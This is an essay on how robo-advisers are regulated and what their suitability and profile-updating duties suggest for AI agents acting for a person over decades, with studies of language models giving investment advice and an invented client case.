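# What robo-adviser regulation teaches about AI agents that act for one person over decades

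## How robo-advisers work and how they resemble long-running AI agents

A robo-adviser is an investment adviser that uses software to choose and manage clients' portfolios with little or no human contact. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) traces the first ones to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when Betterment and Wealthfront began to offer small savers a service that human advisers had mostly kept for people with more money to invest. Vanguard, Charles Schwab and other established companies then built their own versions. The median fee across the 16 American providers in Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* was 0.25 percent of assets a year, compared with about 1 percent for a traditional adviser.

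A client can open a robo-adviser account at 30 and still hold it at 80. Throughout that time, the law requires the adviser to know her, act in her interest and keep up with changes in her life, even if nobody at the firm ever speaks to her. Companies now sell AI agents that play a similar role in people's affairs. The duties that come with these agents are unsettled, and robo-advisers are the closest thing to a precedent.

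### From questionnaire to portfolio

Most services start by asking a new client to fill in an online questionnaire about her goals, when she will need the money, her experience as an investor, and whether she would sell if the market fell. Some firms ask a handful of questions and others more than a dozen, and Morningstar found no consensus on which questions to ask. The answers make up her investment profile, which is everything the adviser knows about her finances, experience and goals.

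Software turns the profile into a risk score. The score can reflect both risk tolerance, which is how much risk a client is willing to take, and risk capacity, which is how much loss she can afford. A nervous millionaire has low tolerance but high capacity. Firms weigh the two differently. Betterment emphasizes capacity, Wealthfront scores both, and Morningstar criticized E-Trade's short questionnaire for leaving capacity out. E-Trade uses six risk levels, Schwab 12 and Wealthfront 20.

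Each level on the scale has a model portfolio, a ready-made mix of stocks and bonds such as 90/10, 60/40 or 40/60. The portfolios consist mostly of exchange-traded funds, which track a market index at low cost and trade like shares. Tailoring therefore means choosing one portfolio from a fairly short list.

The mathematics behind the menu is usually mean-variance analysis, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. In its simplest form there is one risky asset, the stock market, and one safe one. The software picks the share *w* of the client's money to put in stocks so as to make expected return, minus a penalty for risk, as large as possible:

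*w* = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ − r is the expected return on stocks above the safe rate, σ² is the variance of stock returns, and γ is the client's risk aversion. Suppose stocks are expected to return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 18 percent. A client with γ = 2 would hold about 77 percent in stocks, and a client with γ = 4 about 39 percent.

In this simple version, γ is the only input specific to the client. Capponi and colleagues note that commercial algorithms hold this coefficient constant and recompute the portfolio only when the client's profile changes. If her true γ drifts from 2 to 4 and nobody updates the profile, she ends up with twice the stock exposure she would choose, even though the calculation is correct.

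After that, the software manages the account mostly on its own. When price changes shift the mix of investments away from its target, the software trades to restore it. Suppose a $100,000 account holds 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds. If stocks rise 30 percent while bonds stay flat, the account holds $78,000 of stocks in a total of $118,000, or 66 percent. Vanguard uses a typical rule, which triggers a rebalance when the drift exceeds 5 percentage points. The software would sell $7,200 of stocks and buy bonds with the proceeds.

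Many services also offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment at a loss to cut the client's tax bill. If a fund she bought for $10,000 is now worth $8,000, the software sells it and immediately buys a similar one, so her market exposure barely changes. She can then use the $2,000 loss to offset taxable gains on other investments. American tax law disallows the loss if the new fund is "substantially identical" to the old one.

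The last step, the periodic check-in, is the least developed. Most firms default to a static portfolio, so the client has to notice when it no longer fits and retake the questionnaire. Betterment and Fidelity Go prompt clients to do so at least once a year. Betterment and Vanguard also offer a glide path, a schedule that moves money from stocks into bonds as the client's target date approaches. A glide path handles ageing well enough, but it doesn't adjust to other changes in the client's life. Wealthfront, by contrast, limited how often clients could revise their answers, according to guidelines that Capponi and colleagues quote. The guidelines allowed one change of risk score a month and suggested that anyone who tried more than three in a year look for another manager.

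Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, point out that robo-advisers mostly manage the portfolio and leave out the estate, retirement and life-stage planning that a human adviser would cover. Morningstar adds that most do not help clients plan how to spend down their savings in retirement. Human advisers have partly filled the gap, and by the start of 2025 all but one of the services Morningstar reviewed offered access to a person.

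### How much money they manage

Morningstar estimated American robo-adviser assets at $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024. That is about 2 percent of the $36.8 trillion held by American investors with between $100,000 and $5 million, and far short of the takeover early enthusiasts predicted. Condor Capital, a wealth manager that tracks the industry, has counted more than $1 trillion, according to The Wealth Advisor.

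The totals are uncertain because most large firms do not report their robo-advice business separately. *Robo-Advisor AUM by Provider* (2026), a comparison site's review of the firms' regulatory filings, found figures for robo-advice alone at only two big providers. Betterment had $69.5 billion in about 1.34 million accounts, and Wealthfront had $47.7 billion in about 687,000. The $1.37 trillion in the filing that covers Fidelity Go is the total for seven programs. Wealthfront, which has the most recent figures, reported $51.7 billion of advisory assets at the end of April 2026, up 39 percent in a year.

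### Who regulates them, and as what

In the United States, a robo-adviser is legally an investment adviser. In their first guidance on these services, staff at the SEC (2017), the federal securities regulator, said that robo-advisers have the full obligations of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, including a fiduciary duty. This is a legal duty to serve another person's interest, and it consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Larger advisers register with the SEC and smaller ones with state regulators, but an exemption lets firms that advise only through an interactive website register with the SEC whatever their size.

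FINRA, a private organization supervised by the SEC, also writes and enforces rules for brokers. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorizes both kinds of business. In the European Union, the governing law is MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, in force since 2018. National regulators enforce it, and its duties apply whether a person or a program gives the advice.

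Advisers and brokers have obligations that last for different lengths of time, which matters a great deal to anyone who delegates for decades. A broker carries out trades for customers. An adviser gives advice for a fee, and often holds a discretionary mandate, which is authority to act within agreed limits without asking each time. Brokers may also recommend investments, and when they do so to ordinary customers, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest requires the recommendation to be in the customer's best interest. M1's *What is an AI financial advisor?* explains that this rule applies when the broker makes the recommendation, while an adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship. An adviser who manages an account therefore has a duty to look again at a sound fund recommended ten years ago, but a broker who recommended the same fund generally doesn't, unless the broker agreed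 to.

One company can offer both brokerage and advisory services. M1, an American investment firm, runs its main do-it-yourself service through a brokerage that is not registered as an adviser, and a newer advice service through a separate company that is. Its *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary* (2026), an SEC-required disclosure, tells clients that the two kinds of service differ. Customers may understandably miss this because both services share a brand.

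"Know your customer" also has two meanings. In banking, it usually means confirming a customer's identity and screening her against sanctions lists to keep out money launderers. In investment regulation, it means learning enough about her finances, experience and goals to serve her properly. A firm can complete the identity check without knowing that its customer has retired. The investment meaning covers both profile updating, the duty to refresh what the adviser knows about the client, and suitability, the requirement that advice fit the client's profile.

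### What an AI agent has in common with a robo-adviser

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions, such as buying, booking or trading, for a person called its principal. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want when their instructions, and the signals developers use in training, capture only part of it. Writers on alignment often discuss a single task or conversation. Long-horizon delegation, where someone hands decisions to an agent for years, adds a complication because the person may change.

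A robo-adviser already works under these conditions. Its instructions are incomplete, since a dozen answers on a web form can't cover everything a client might care about. Its authority is wide. Capponi and colleagues describe a range from services where the client approves every trade to services where the software trades on its own, which they say would be better called "robo-managers". It rarely contacts the client, perhaps sending one prompt a year that the client may ignore.

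The client's risk aversion also changes. In Capponi and colleagues' model, it depends on her age, market and economic conditions, and personal shocks such as a change of income. The software can track her age and the market on its own, but it gets information about personal shocks only when she interacts with it. I expect the same of most AI agents. A shopping or travel agent can track prices by the minute and still rely on year-old information about its user.

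Robo-advisers differ from general agents in what they can do and what they may know. A robo-adviser chooses among a small set of funds, so its worst routine error is choosing the wrong mix. A general agent can take many more kinds of action, and each can go wrong. It may also have much more information about the person. For example, an agent with access to someone's email and calendar could detect signs of a divorce that wouldn't appear in a brokerage account.

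### AI agents that trade, in 2026

In January 2025 Morningstar reported that none of the robo-advice providers it covered yet expected to use AI to generate recommendations, because the risks of invented facts and leaked personal data were too great. Providers remained cautious about this for about a year and a half.

The largest launch came from Robinhood, an American brokerage with roughly 29 million customers. On May 27, 2026, it began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can use only the money the customer deposits in that account. In September the company opened a version for people with no technical skill. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers of this version pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and type instructions in plain English. An instruction can be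 a single order or a standing one, which Robinhood calls a Loop, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and can require it to ask for confirmation first. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts under the earlier version, which required technical skill.

Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows one is much like a customer who asks the internet or a friend. In its May announcement, it warned that agents may "act on incomplete or outdated information" and made customers responsible for monitoring them. On that view, a Loop can run for years and no one has a duty to ask whether the customer still wants it. Members of Congress have questioned the arrangement.

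Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a similar tool, Coinbase for Agents, on June 11, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

M1 took the other legal route. Its M1 Advisor, which launched in July 2026 and is still in beta testing, answers clients' questions about their portfolios in conversation, and the company behind it is an SEC-registered adviser with a fiduciary duty. However, M1's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026) excludes general guidance about a client's wider finances from that duty, and states that the firm does not monitor holdings elsewhere and cannot verify what clients report about them. The firm was tiny at launch, with two accounts and $633,573 in its first filing, so it offers little evidence yet of how AI advice under a fiduciary duty works in practice.

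### An invented client

Ruth is an invented client whose life includes a test case for each of the duties. She opens an account with an ordinary American robo-adviser at 30 and still has it at 82, when her story ends.

| Age | What happens to Ruth | What the adviser's own records show |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | She deposits $15,000 for retirement, and her answers put her in a portfolio of 90 percent stocks and 10 percent bonds | Her answers |
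| 38 | The stock market crashes, and she is frightened enough to want to sell | The crash in full, but her fear only if she acts on it |
| 45 | She divorces, and withdraws a third of the account to buy her former husband's share of the house | A large withdrawal with no reason attached |
| 52 | She concludes that her religion forbids her to earn interest, which rules out bond funds | Nothing |
| 66 | She retires and begins to live on the account | Deposits stop and withdrawals start, at an age the firm could have predicted |
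| 79 | She begins to lose mental capacity | Perhaps some unusual withdrawals or repeated failed logins |

The events differ in how much a program could work out without asking. It can easily anticipate retirement from Ruth's date of birth. It can't detect her religious change, so until she reports it, the program will keep buying bond funds for her whenever it rebalances, as she once agreed. At 79, asking becomes unreliable, because Ruth can still fill in the questionnaire but may no longer understand what her answers will do.

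## Suitability: fitting decisions to what is known of the client

Suitability, the fit between advice and the client's profile, depends on what the adviser knew and reasonably believed at the time. An adviser who puts a retired client's rent money into speculative options has given unsuitable advice even if the options pay off. The SEC proposed a separate suitability rule for American advisers in 1994 but never adopted it. Its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) instead treats suitability as part of an adviser's fiduciary duty.

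### Four answers to one request

Suppose a 70-year-old former options trader lives on her savings and wants to put all of them into a fund that doubles the stock market's daily movements. Whether she can do so depends on the standard that binds the firm.

A firm that only carries out instructions places the order. Robinhood takes roughly this position about the AI agents it hosts.

The European Union's MiFID II rules set a light test, called appropriateness, for firms that sell complex products without advising on them. The firm must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience of that kind of product. If she doesn't seem to understand it, the firm must warn her but may still go ahead if she insists. The former trader passes because she understands the fund very well, and the firm has no duty to ask whether she can afford to lose the money.

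When the firm gives advice or manages the portfolio, MiFID II's suitability rules require it to ask about the client's finances, including her ability to bear losses, and her goals, including her risk tolerance. The fund is unsuitable for her because a bad year could cost her the money she lives on.

Advice in the client's best interest must be suitable, but suitability alone may not be enough. Suppose the adviser recommends an ordinary mix of stocks and bonds to her, and can fill the stock portion with either of two index funds that track the same market, one charging 0.03 percent a year and the other 0.80 percent. Both are suitable, but an adviser with a duty to act in her best interest needs a good reason to choose the expensive one. The SEC does not always require the cheapest product, but it does require advisers to weigh cost among other factors, including liquidity, volatility, time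 horizon and exit costs. It also expects the adviser to investigate a product before recommending it.

### Inquiry first, then belief

According to the SEC, the adviser first makes a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives and then forms a reasonable belief that the advice serves them.

For an ordinary client, the inquiry must at least cover her investment profile, which the SEC says includes her financial sophistication. What else the adviser must ask depends on the job. An adviser who draws up a comprehensive financial plan would generally also need her income, investments, debts, marital status, tax status and insurance policies. In a continuing relationship, the adviser will usually have to update the profile.

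The second step includes asking whether the adviser recommends an investment only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks" and for whom the possible benefits justify those risks. The adviser has to judge this against the whole portfolio under management. A derivative may be in a cautious client's interest if it hedges against interest-rate changes, but may not be if it is held as a bet.

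A footnote covers clients who give wrong information. Once an adviser has made a reasonable inquiry, it can generally rely on what the client says about her financial circumstances. If she turns out to have misled the adviser, the SEC would not find that it had broken its duty. This protection depends on the inquiry, so a firm that never asked about debt can't defend itself by pointing out that the client never mentioned any.

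### What the form has to do

A robo-adviser often can't make up for a bad form by talking to the client, as a human adviser can. This was the concern behind the SEC staff's 2017 guidance, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted in its *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The staff looked at a range of questionnaires and found that some firms built a portfolio from age, income and goals alone. Some forms gave clients no room to add context, and some services had no way for anyone to ask clients follow-up questions or help them fill in the form.

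The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions draw out enough information to support both the first recommendation and the continuing advice, and whether the questions are clear, with examples or pop-up explanations where a client might need them. They also suggested that firms consider whether they do anything about contradictory answers. The guidance gives the examples of a client who wants a conservative strategy but would like to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, which are risky, and an elderly client who reports a long time horizon. The software could alert the client and suggest that she reconsider, or flag the answers for the firm to follow up.

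Many services also let the client use a slider to choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, sometimes one the firm considers unsuitable for her. The staff suggested that firms explain why another portfolio might fit better and alert the client when her choice conflicts with her stated goal, but did not tell firms to refuse the choice.

All of this is guidance, phrased as things a firm "may wish to consider". It sets no minimum number of questions, so a firm with a six-question form cannot know in advance whether six is enough.

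### Being willing and being able

The words "can and are willing" cover both risk capacity and risk tolerance, and the two can point to very different portfolios.

Take a man of 35 who has saved $60,000 for a house he will buy in two years, and who needs at least $50,000 on the day. He is relaxed about markets and says truthfully that he would sit through a 45 percent loss. Suppose the adviser plans for a crash in which stocks halve and bonds hold their value. If *T* is the largest loss he is willing to take, *C* the largest he can afford, and *d* the fall in stocks, the most he should hold in stocks is

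*w* = min(*T*, *C*) / *d*

His tolerance alone would allow 90 percent in stocks (0.45 / 0.5). His capacity for loss is $10,000 out of $60,000, or 16.7 percent, which allows only 33 percent in stocks (0.167 / 0.5). If the crash comes, the 90/10 portfolio leaves him with $33,000 and unable to buy the house, while the 33/67 portfolio leaves him with $50,000.

The formula uses the lower figure because the SEC's phrase says "and". Averaging the two figures would put him at about 62 percent in stocks, and the crash would leave him roughly $8,500 short. A nervous millionaire has the opposite limits. She could afford to lose half her money but can't bear to lose a tenth, so the formula gives her 20 percent in stocks. That may cost her a good deal of growth over the years, and an adviser might reasonably tell her so, but she is entitled to be cautious with her own money.

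A form can measure capacity better than tolerance, because capacity depends mostly on facts, such as income, debts and when the client needs the money. To report her tolerance, the client has to guess how she would feel in a situation she may never have been in.

### What the questionnaires capture

In 2016 Tertilt and Scholz examined 13 robo-advisers, seven German, three British and three American. They sorted the firms' questions into 35 types and traced how the answers led to a risk profile and a portfolio. Ross (2019) summarizes their findings in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*. Most of the questionnaires fell below the usual threshold on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing. Some firms also asked questions that had no effect on the risk assessment. Asking a question and ignoring the answer is arguably worse than not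 asking it, because a client who answers a question about her income will assume that the firm uses the answer.

If the forms measured clients well and firms broadly agreed on how to invest for them, the same person would get similar portfolios from every firm. Boreiko and Massarotti (2020), in *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*, tested this in 2019 with 25 American and 28 German services. They entered three invented clients into each service. All three were 48, had the same income and sum to invest, and differed mainly in their attitude to risk.

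| Invented client | Average share in stocks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 73% | 18% | 100% |

On average, the services gave the three clients different recommendations, but the choice of service could matter more than the client's attitude to risk. At least one firm recommended that the conservative client hold only stocks, and at least one recommended just 18 percent in stocks for the aggressive client. In Boreiko and Massarotti's regressions, the client's risk profile explained 28 percent of the variation in the recommended stock share. Adding the firm's country and the make-up of its product list raised that to 58 percent. Firms whose lists contained more stock funds recommended more stocks, and the effect was strongest for the conservative client.

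Part of the spread may come from the test itself. The invented clients were all saving for retirement at 48 with a horizon of three to five years, the sort of inconsistency the SEC staff wanted firms to catch. A firm that gave more weight to the horizon would choose bonds, and one that gave more weight to the goal would choose stocks. Either way, the client would get a portfolio without learning that her answers conflicted.

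Boreiko and Massarotti cite an earlier study of human advisers at traditional firms, in which clients' characteristics explained only about 12 percent of the variation in recommended stock holdings. That figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs, because the earlier study used real clients and theirs used three client profiles designed to differ. Still, robo-advisers' forms probably capture more about clients than many human advisers act on.

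Robo-advisers also leave out client characteristics that matter in theory. Scherer and Lehner (2022) collected about 243,000 pairs of client characteristics and recommended portfolios from 16 German services, which held about 78 percent of the money in that market. The services largely ignored the size and riskiness of the client's future earnings. A tenured teacher and a stockbroker of the same age and savings should hold different portfolios, since the stockbroker's salary already rises and falls with the market. In a separate study, *What drives robo advice*, Scherer and Lehner ran 151,200 combinations of answers through one of the largest American robo-advisers and found that the type of goal and the time horizon had the most influence on the recommended stock share. Little seems to have changed since. *Interpretable multimodal reasoning for robo-advisory*, a January 2026 paper that proposes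 a more elaborate system, still describes most services as relying on simple risk questionnaires and ready-made portfolios.

Even a sensible question about risk can get different answers depending on the order of its options. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, surveyed 3,146 experienced American investors and asked how large a fall in a $100,000 portfolio they could tolerate over a year. When the largest loss, 40 percent, was at the bottom of the list, 28 percent of respondents chose it, compared with 39 percent when it was at the top. The effect did not appear for factual questions such as age.

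Yan and colleagues ran a randomized trial at a large Chinese robo-adviser, where 7,141 clients filled in an 11-question risk survey with real money at stake. Half saw the riskiest answers listed first, and half saw the safest first. In the riskiest-first group, 57 percent of clients landed in the highest of five risk categories, against 48 percent in the other group. Among clients who bought the firm's automated portfolios, those who saw the riskiest answers first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the most aggressive portfolio, when the average purchase was 27,840 yuan. Yan and colleagues expect a larger effect in the United States, where the software invests without asking the client to approve each trade.

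### Language models as advisers

A chatbot could in principle fix much of what is wrong with online forms, because it can explain a term, notice a contradiction and ask what the client meant. The SEC staff found all three missing from the forms.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a chatbot could learn an investor's preferences through conversation. Each of 60 participants read a short story about an investor and played that investor while the chatbot tried to work out three preferences hidden in the story. The chatbot got 70 percent of them right on average, and a human expert given the same task got 85 percent. For two of the three investors it came close to the expert. For the third, a risk-taker who looks for undervalued companies, its accuracy fell to 53 percent, where guessing would give 50.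 Participants mixed up technical terms and contradicted themselves, and the chatbot sometimes recorded preferences they had never expressed instead of resolving the contradiction.

The participants then discussed four stocks with the chatbot and ranked them, and Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's. When the chatbot had no profile of the participant, the correlation was 0.11. It rose to 0.48 with a mostly correct profile and fell to −0.23 with a mostly wrong one, so a bad profile was worse than none. The participants didn't notice the difference and trusted the personalized and unpersonalized chatbots about equally. In a second comparison, they were more willing to use a chatbot with an outgoing personality than a conscientious one, even though their rankings were worse after talking to the outgoing one.

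That study used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even at the time, and a current model would very likely make fewer mistakes in the interview. The participants' failure to notice the mistakes is harder to dismiss, because better models don't make clients more expert.

Later experiments skip the interview and give the model a complete client profile. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 synthetic clients and a list of 20 investment products, then used simple statistical models to find which facts about a client predicted the recommendations. For the share in stocks, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88 percent of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55 percent with the newer GPT-5.4. Income had little weight, and age and time horizon ranked well behind risk tolerance for most of the OpenAI models. The share in stocks changed little when the models had to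 search the web first. Ross and Lo point out that suitability requires both willingness and capacity to take risk, and that the recommendations depended almost entirely on willingness. A single conversation would not reveal this, because each recommendation came with a fluent explanation that mentioned the client's circumstances.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral. An American household survey had asked the same families in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale, and 41 percent gave a different answer the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to each model twice, changing only that answer. Where it had changed, the recommended stock share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.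 Asking twice with the same answer moved it by at most 4 points.

Advice should move somewhat when a client's answer changes. To work out how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard result from the theory of psychological testing, which treats an answer as a mixture of the person's real attitude and noise. The best estimate of the attitude is

estimate = *m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

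Here *x* is the client's answer, and *m* is the answer predicted from her age, wealth and other facts. The reliability of the answer, ρ, is the correlation between the same people's answers on the two occasions, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. In the survey ρ was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33. When a client's answer moves up one level, the adviser should raise its estimate of her attitude by a third of a level. The models moved their advice between 2.4 and 3.3 times as far as this justifies.

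That multiple depends on some strong assumptions. One survey came before the 2008 crash and the other after it, and some people had surely changed their minds for good reasons. If the answers were much more reliable, with ρ at 0.8, the excess would shrink to between 1.3 and 1.5 times for six of the models and almost vanish for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The raw swing is safer to rely on because it requires no theory, and it shows that a client who ticks the neighbouring box can get a very different portfolio.

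The newer models do take some account of capacity. For clients who gave the boldest answer on a scale from 0 to 10, they allocated an average of 85 percent to stocks if the client was under 40, and 55 percent if the client was 60 or over. For clients who gave the most cautious answer, two of the models allocated nothing to stocks, regardless of age, wealth or horizon.

Bakshi and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding three more questions about money made the advice more cautious, but for most models it did not make the advice steadier relative to the differences between clients. Warning the models that answers about risk are unreliable reduced the swing, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Some of those clients may have ticked the wrong box, but the rest received advice that went against what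 they wanted.

Asking the client worked much better. In a further test, the model asked about a new answer that differed by one level from the previous one. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted swing in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. If the client said the change was deliberate, the models followed it at least as fully as before. The client's replies were scripted and perfectly clear. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether a model would ask unprompted. Still, the result supports the SEC staff's 2017 suggestion to take contradictions back to the client.

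Benchmarks have started to test suitability. *ShiJianBench* (2026), which tests AI investment advisers over long periods, uses a language model to score how well each reply fits the user's risk profile, holdings, goals and worries. Any reply that urges the user to take unsuitable risks fails.

### A short form as an objective

A risk questionnaire poses a small version of the alignment problem, because a few answers stand in for what the client wants, much as a rating or test score stands in for the intended behavior when a developer trains an AI system. The system then scores well on the substitute, and its performance figures don't measure how far that substitute is from what was wanted. A robo-adviser can match all its clients to the portfolios their answers call for and still put many of them in the wrong portfolio.

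Investment law requires an adviser to inquire about the client in proportion to the job, and it holds the adviser responsible for the quality of that inquiry. It doesn't require a complete specification of the client, which no adviser could provide. A firm can therefore breach its duty of care if its questionnaire collects too little relevant information to support its advice, even when its software works as designed. SEC examiners criticized some firms' questionnaires on these grounds in 2021. The relevance of the questions matters more than their number, so one question about when the client needs the money can be more useful than five about her temperament. Tertilt and Scholz found firms asking questions whose answers they never used, and the extra questions about money in the 2026 experiment mostly failed to make the advice more stable.

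Applied to AI agents, the proportionality rule would make what an agent must find out depend on what it has authority to do. An agent that books a single flight needs the dates and a budget, while one that runs a household's finances for years needs to know about debts, dependants and plans. Under the SEC's approach, the provider of the second agent could not excuse a bad decision by saying that the user never mentioned them. The rule's weak point is its reliance on the word "reasonable", because regulators have had decades of cases to work out what it means for investments but have no comparable cases for an agent that also handles someone's travel, shopping and medical appointments.

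### Ruth at 30

Ruth has $15,000, 90 percent of it in stocks, and her retirement is 36 years away. If stocks halved tomorrow, she would lose $6,750 and have decades to make it up, so on those facts the portfolio is easy to defend.

Suppose, though, that the $15,000 is all the money Ruth has and that her job is insecure. If she is laid off in a recession, she may have to sell stocks when prices are low to pay her rent. Her capacity for risk is much lower than her age suggests. A form that asked only for her age, her income and her reaction to a falling market would not reveal this, and the firm would have trouble showing that it made a reasonable inquiry. If the form did ask about emergency savings and Ruth claimed to have six months' worth, the firm could generally rely on her answer.

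Ruth's risk tolerance is harder to establish. At 30 she has never owned stocks in a crash, so she is guessing when she ticks "I would hold on", and at 38 she will find out that she guessed too high. People her age are the least consistent on this question. In the survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, 53 percent of those under 40 gave a different answer two years later, and for them a change of one level moved the share of stocks the models recommended by about 32 percentage points. If Ruth had ticked the next box down, an AI adviser of that kind might have put her at 58 percent in stocks instead of 90.

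## The duty to keep the client's profile current

Ruth's answers describe her as she was when she filled in the form at 30, and the portfolio based on them may suit her less after each change in her life. The duty to update her profile is meant to detect when that happens.

Regulators have designed the duty in three ways. Some rules require the firm to ask the client for updated information whenever that is reasonable, some require it to ask at fixed intervals, and some require it only to remind the client to report changes. One firm may be subject to all three.

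### A standard: ask when circumstances call for it

In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC wrote that an adviser to an ordinary client will generally need to update the client's profile, so that the adviser still understands her objectives and can adjust its advice. The SEC set no interval for these updates. How often they are needed depends on the circumstances, including whether the adviser knows of events that may have made the profile wrong or incomplete.

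According to the SEC, an adviser who draws up a financial plan and keeps advising on it could be obliged to make a new inquiry if, for example, the relevant tax law changes or the adviser learns that the client has retired or had a change in marital status. A trigger event is a known change of this kind.

In its 2018 proposal, the SEC wrote that an adviser "must" update the client's profile to reflect changed circumstances. It dropped "must" from the final version and explained in a footnote that any obligation to update depends on what is reasonable. The same footnote exempts one-time advice, so someone who pays once for a financial plan can't expect the planner to check on her five years later.

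A robo-adviser's client is in a stronger position because she usually pays an annual percentage of her assets, and the SEC expects relatively extensive monitoring from advisers paid that way. She and the firm can agree on how often it will monitor her account, provided it fully discloses the arrangement and she gives informed consent, but she can't waive the fiduciary duty itself. Monitoring an account is easier than keeping a profile current. Software can confirm every day that Ruth still holds 90 percent stocks even if no one has checked whether that allocation still suits her.

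The standard's weakness is that it depends heavily on what the adviser knows. Any firm can read about a new tax law, but a client's divorce is harder to learn about. A human adviser might hear of it in passing, but a robo-adviser has few such conversations, so a firm that never asks may never learn of the change that would oblige it to ask. Awareness of events is only one of the circumstances that count, and a firm that had not checked with a client for ten years would struggle to argue that it still reasonably understood the client. But the SEC did not say whether two or five years would be too long. SEC examiners later found robo-advisers that did not check back with their clients.

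### A calendar: ask at fixed intervals

Rule 3a-4 under the Investment Company Act, the 1940 law that governs mutual funds, does set intervals, although the SEC wrote it to solve a different problem. When one manager with discretion over thousands of small accounts invests them all in the same model portfolio, the accounts together look a lot like a mutual fund, which must register under the Act. In 1980 the SEC proposed to exempt firms that treat their clients as individuals. Commenters opposed the rule, and the SEC did not adopt a revised version until 1997, in *Status of Investment Advisory Programs under the Investment Company Act of 1940*.

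The eCFR's *Status of investment advisory programs*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the current text. To qualify, a firm has to stay in touch with each client as follows:

- When she opens the account, the firm obtains information about her financial situation and investment objectives, and lets her put reasonable restrictions on how it manages her money.
- At least once a year, it contacts her to find out whether her situation or objectives have changed and whether she wants to add or alter restrictions.
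- At least once a quarter, it tells her in writing to get in touch if anything has changed, and gives her a way to do so.
- Staff who are knowledgeable about the account and its management are reasonably available to talk to her.

Some commenters thought the yearly contact made the quarterly notice redundant. The SEC disagreed, because a firm only has to send the notice, but in the yearly contact it must actively try to get information from the client. An email with a questionnaire can be enough for the yearly contact, while a banner that appears when the client happens to log in is arguably closer to a notice.

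The SEC accepted in 1997 that a firm could manage accounts with a computerized model and still treat clients as individuals, but its rule requires knowledgeable staff who can discuss and explain the investment decisions. As written, the rule would not protect an AI adviser that handled every client inquiry itself.

Rule 3a-4 is also weaker than a duty to ask every year. It is a nonexclusive safe harbor, so a firm that meets its conditions does not count as a fund, but a firm that misses a condition can still argue that it isn't a fund. The SEC dropped its proposals to require written procedures and records, so the rule itself does not require a firm to keep proof that it asked.

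Since the end of 2021, Canada's duty to know the client has included regular reviews. National Instrument 31-103 requires firms to review a client's information at least every 12 months if they have discretionary authority over her account, and at least every 36 months for most other accounts. A firm that learns of a significant change must update the information within a reasonable time, even if no review is due. The regular reviews are therefore a way to catch changes that nobody reports.

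In the European Union, a firm that offers periodic suitability assessments under MiFID II must carry them out at least once a year, and more often for some clients and products. British firms have the same minimum for investments under the MiFID rules, according to the law firm Proskauer. Besides giving the client a new questionnaire, the firm has to check whether her existing investments still suit her.

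### A notice: leave it to the client

American brokers have a lighter obligation. The SEC's record-keeping rule, Rule 17a-3, requires a broker to send the customer a copy of the details it holds about her within 30 days of opening the account, and at least every 36 months after that. The requirement applies to accounts for which the broker has had to judge suitability in the past 36 months. The customer can correct any errors, but if she doesn't reply, the old details stay on file.

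The quarterly message in Rule 3a-4 works the same way. These notices cost little to send and don't intrude on the client's privacy, and she knows more about her own life than any firm does. But she also has to recognize which changes matter to a portfolio, and few people going through a divorce will think of their risk score. By 45, Ruth will have received about 60 of these notices, and if the earlier ones were irrelevant, she could easily ignore one that matters.

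### When the client says nothing

A firm that has tried every reasonable way of reaching a client and still has no information from her keeps its safe harbor under Rule 3a-4, according to an SEC footnote. This makes sense in a rule about which firms count as funds, because a firm shouldn't be treated as a mutual fund just because its clients stop responding. But the footnote doesn't cover what the firm should do with the silent client's money. The record-keeping rule for brokers similarly excuses a broker from having details that a customer failed to supply.

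The 2019 interpretation doesn't specifically address a client's silence. It protects advisers whose clients mislead them, but that wouldn't help the firm here, because Ruth didn't mislead it. She told the truth at 30 and hasn't been in touch since, so the firm would have to defend its own decision to keep relying on an old answer.

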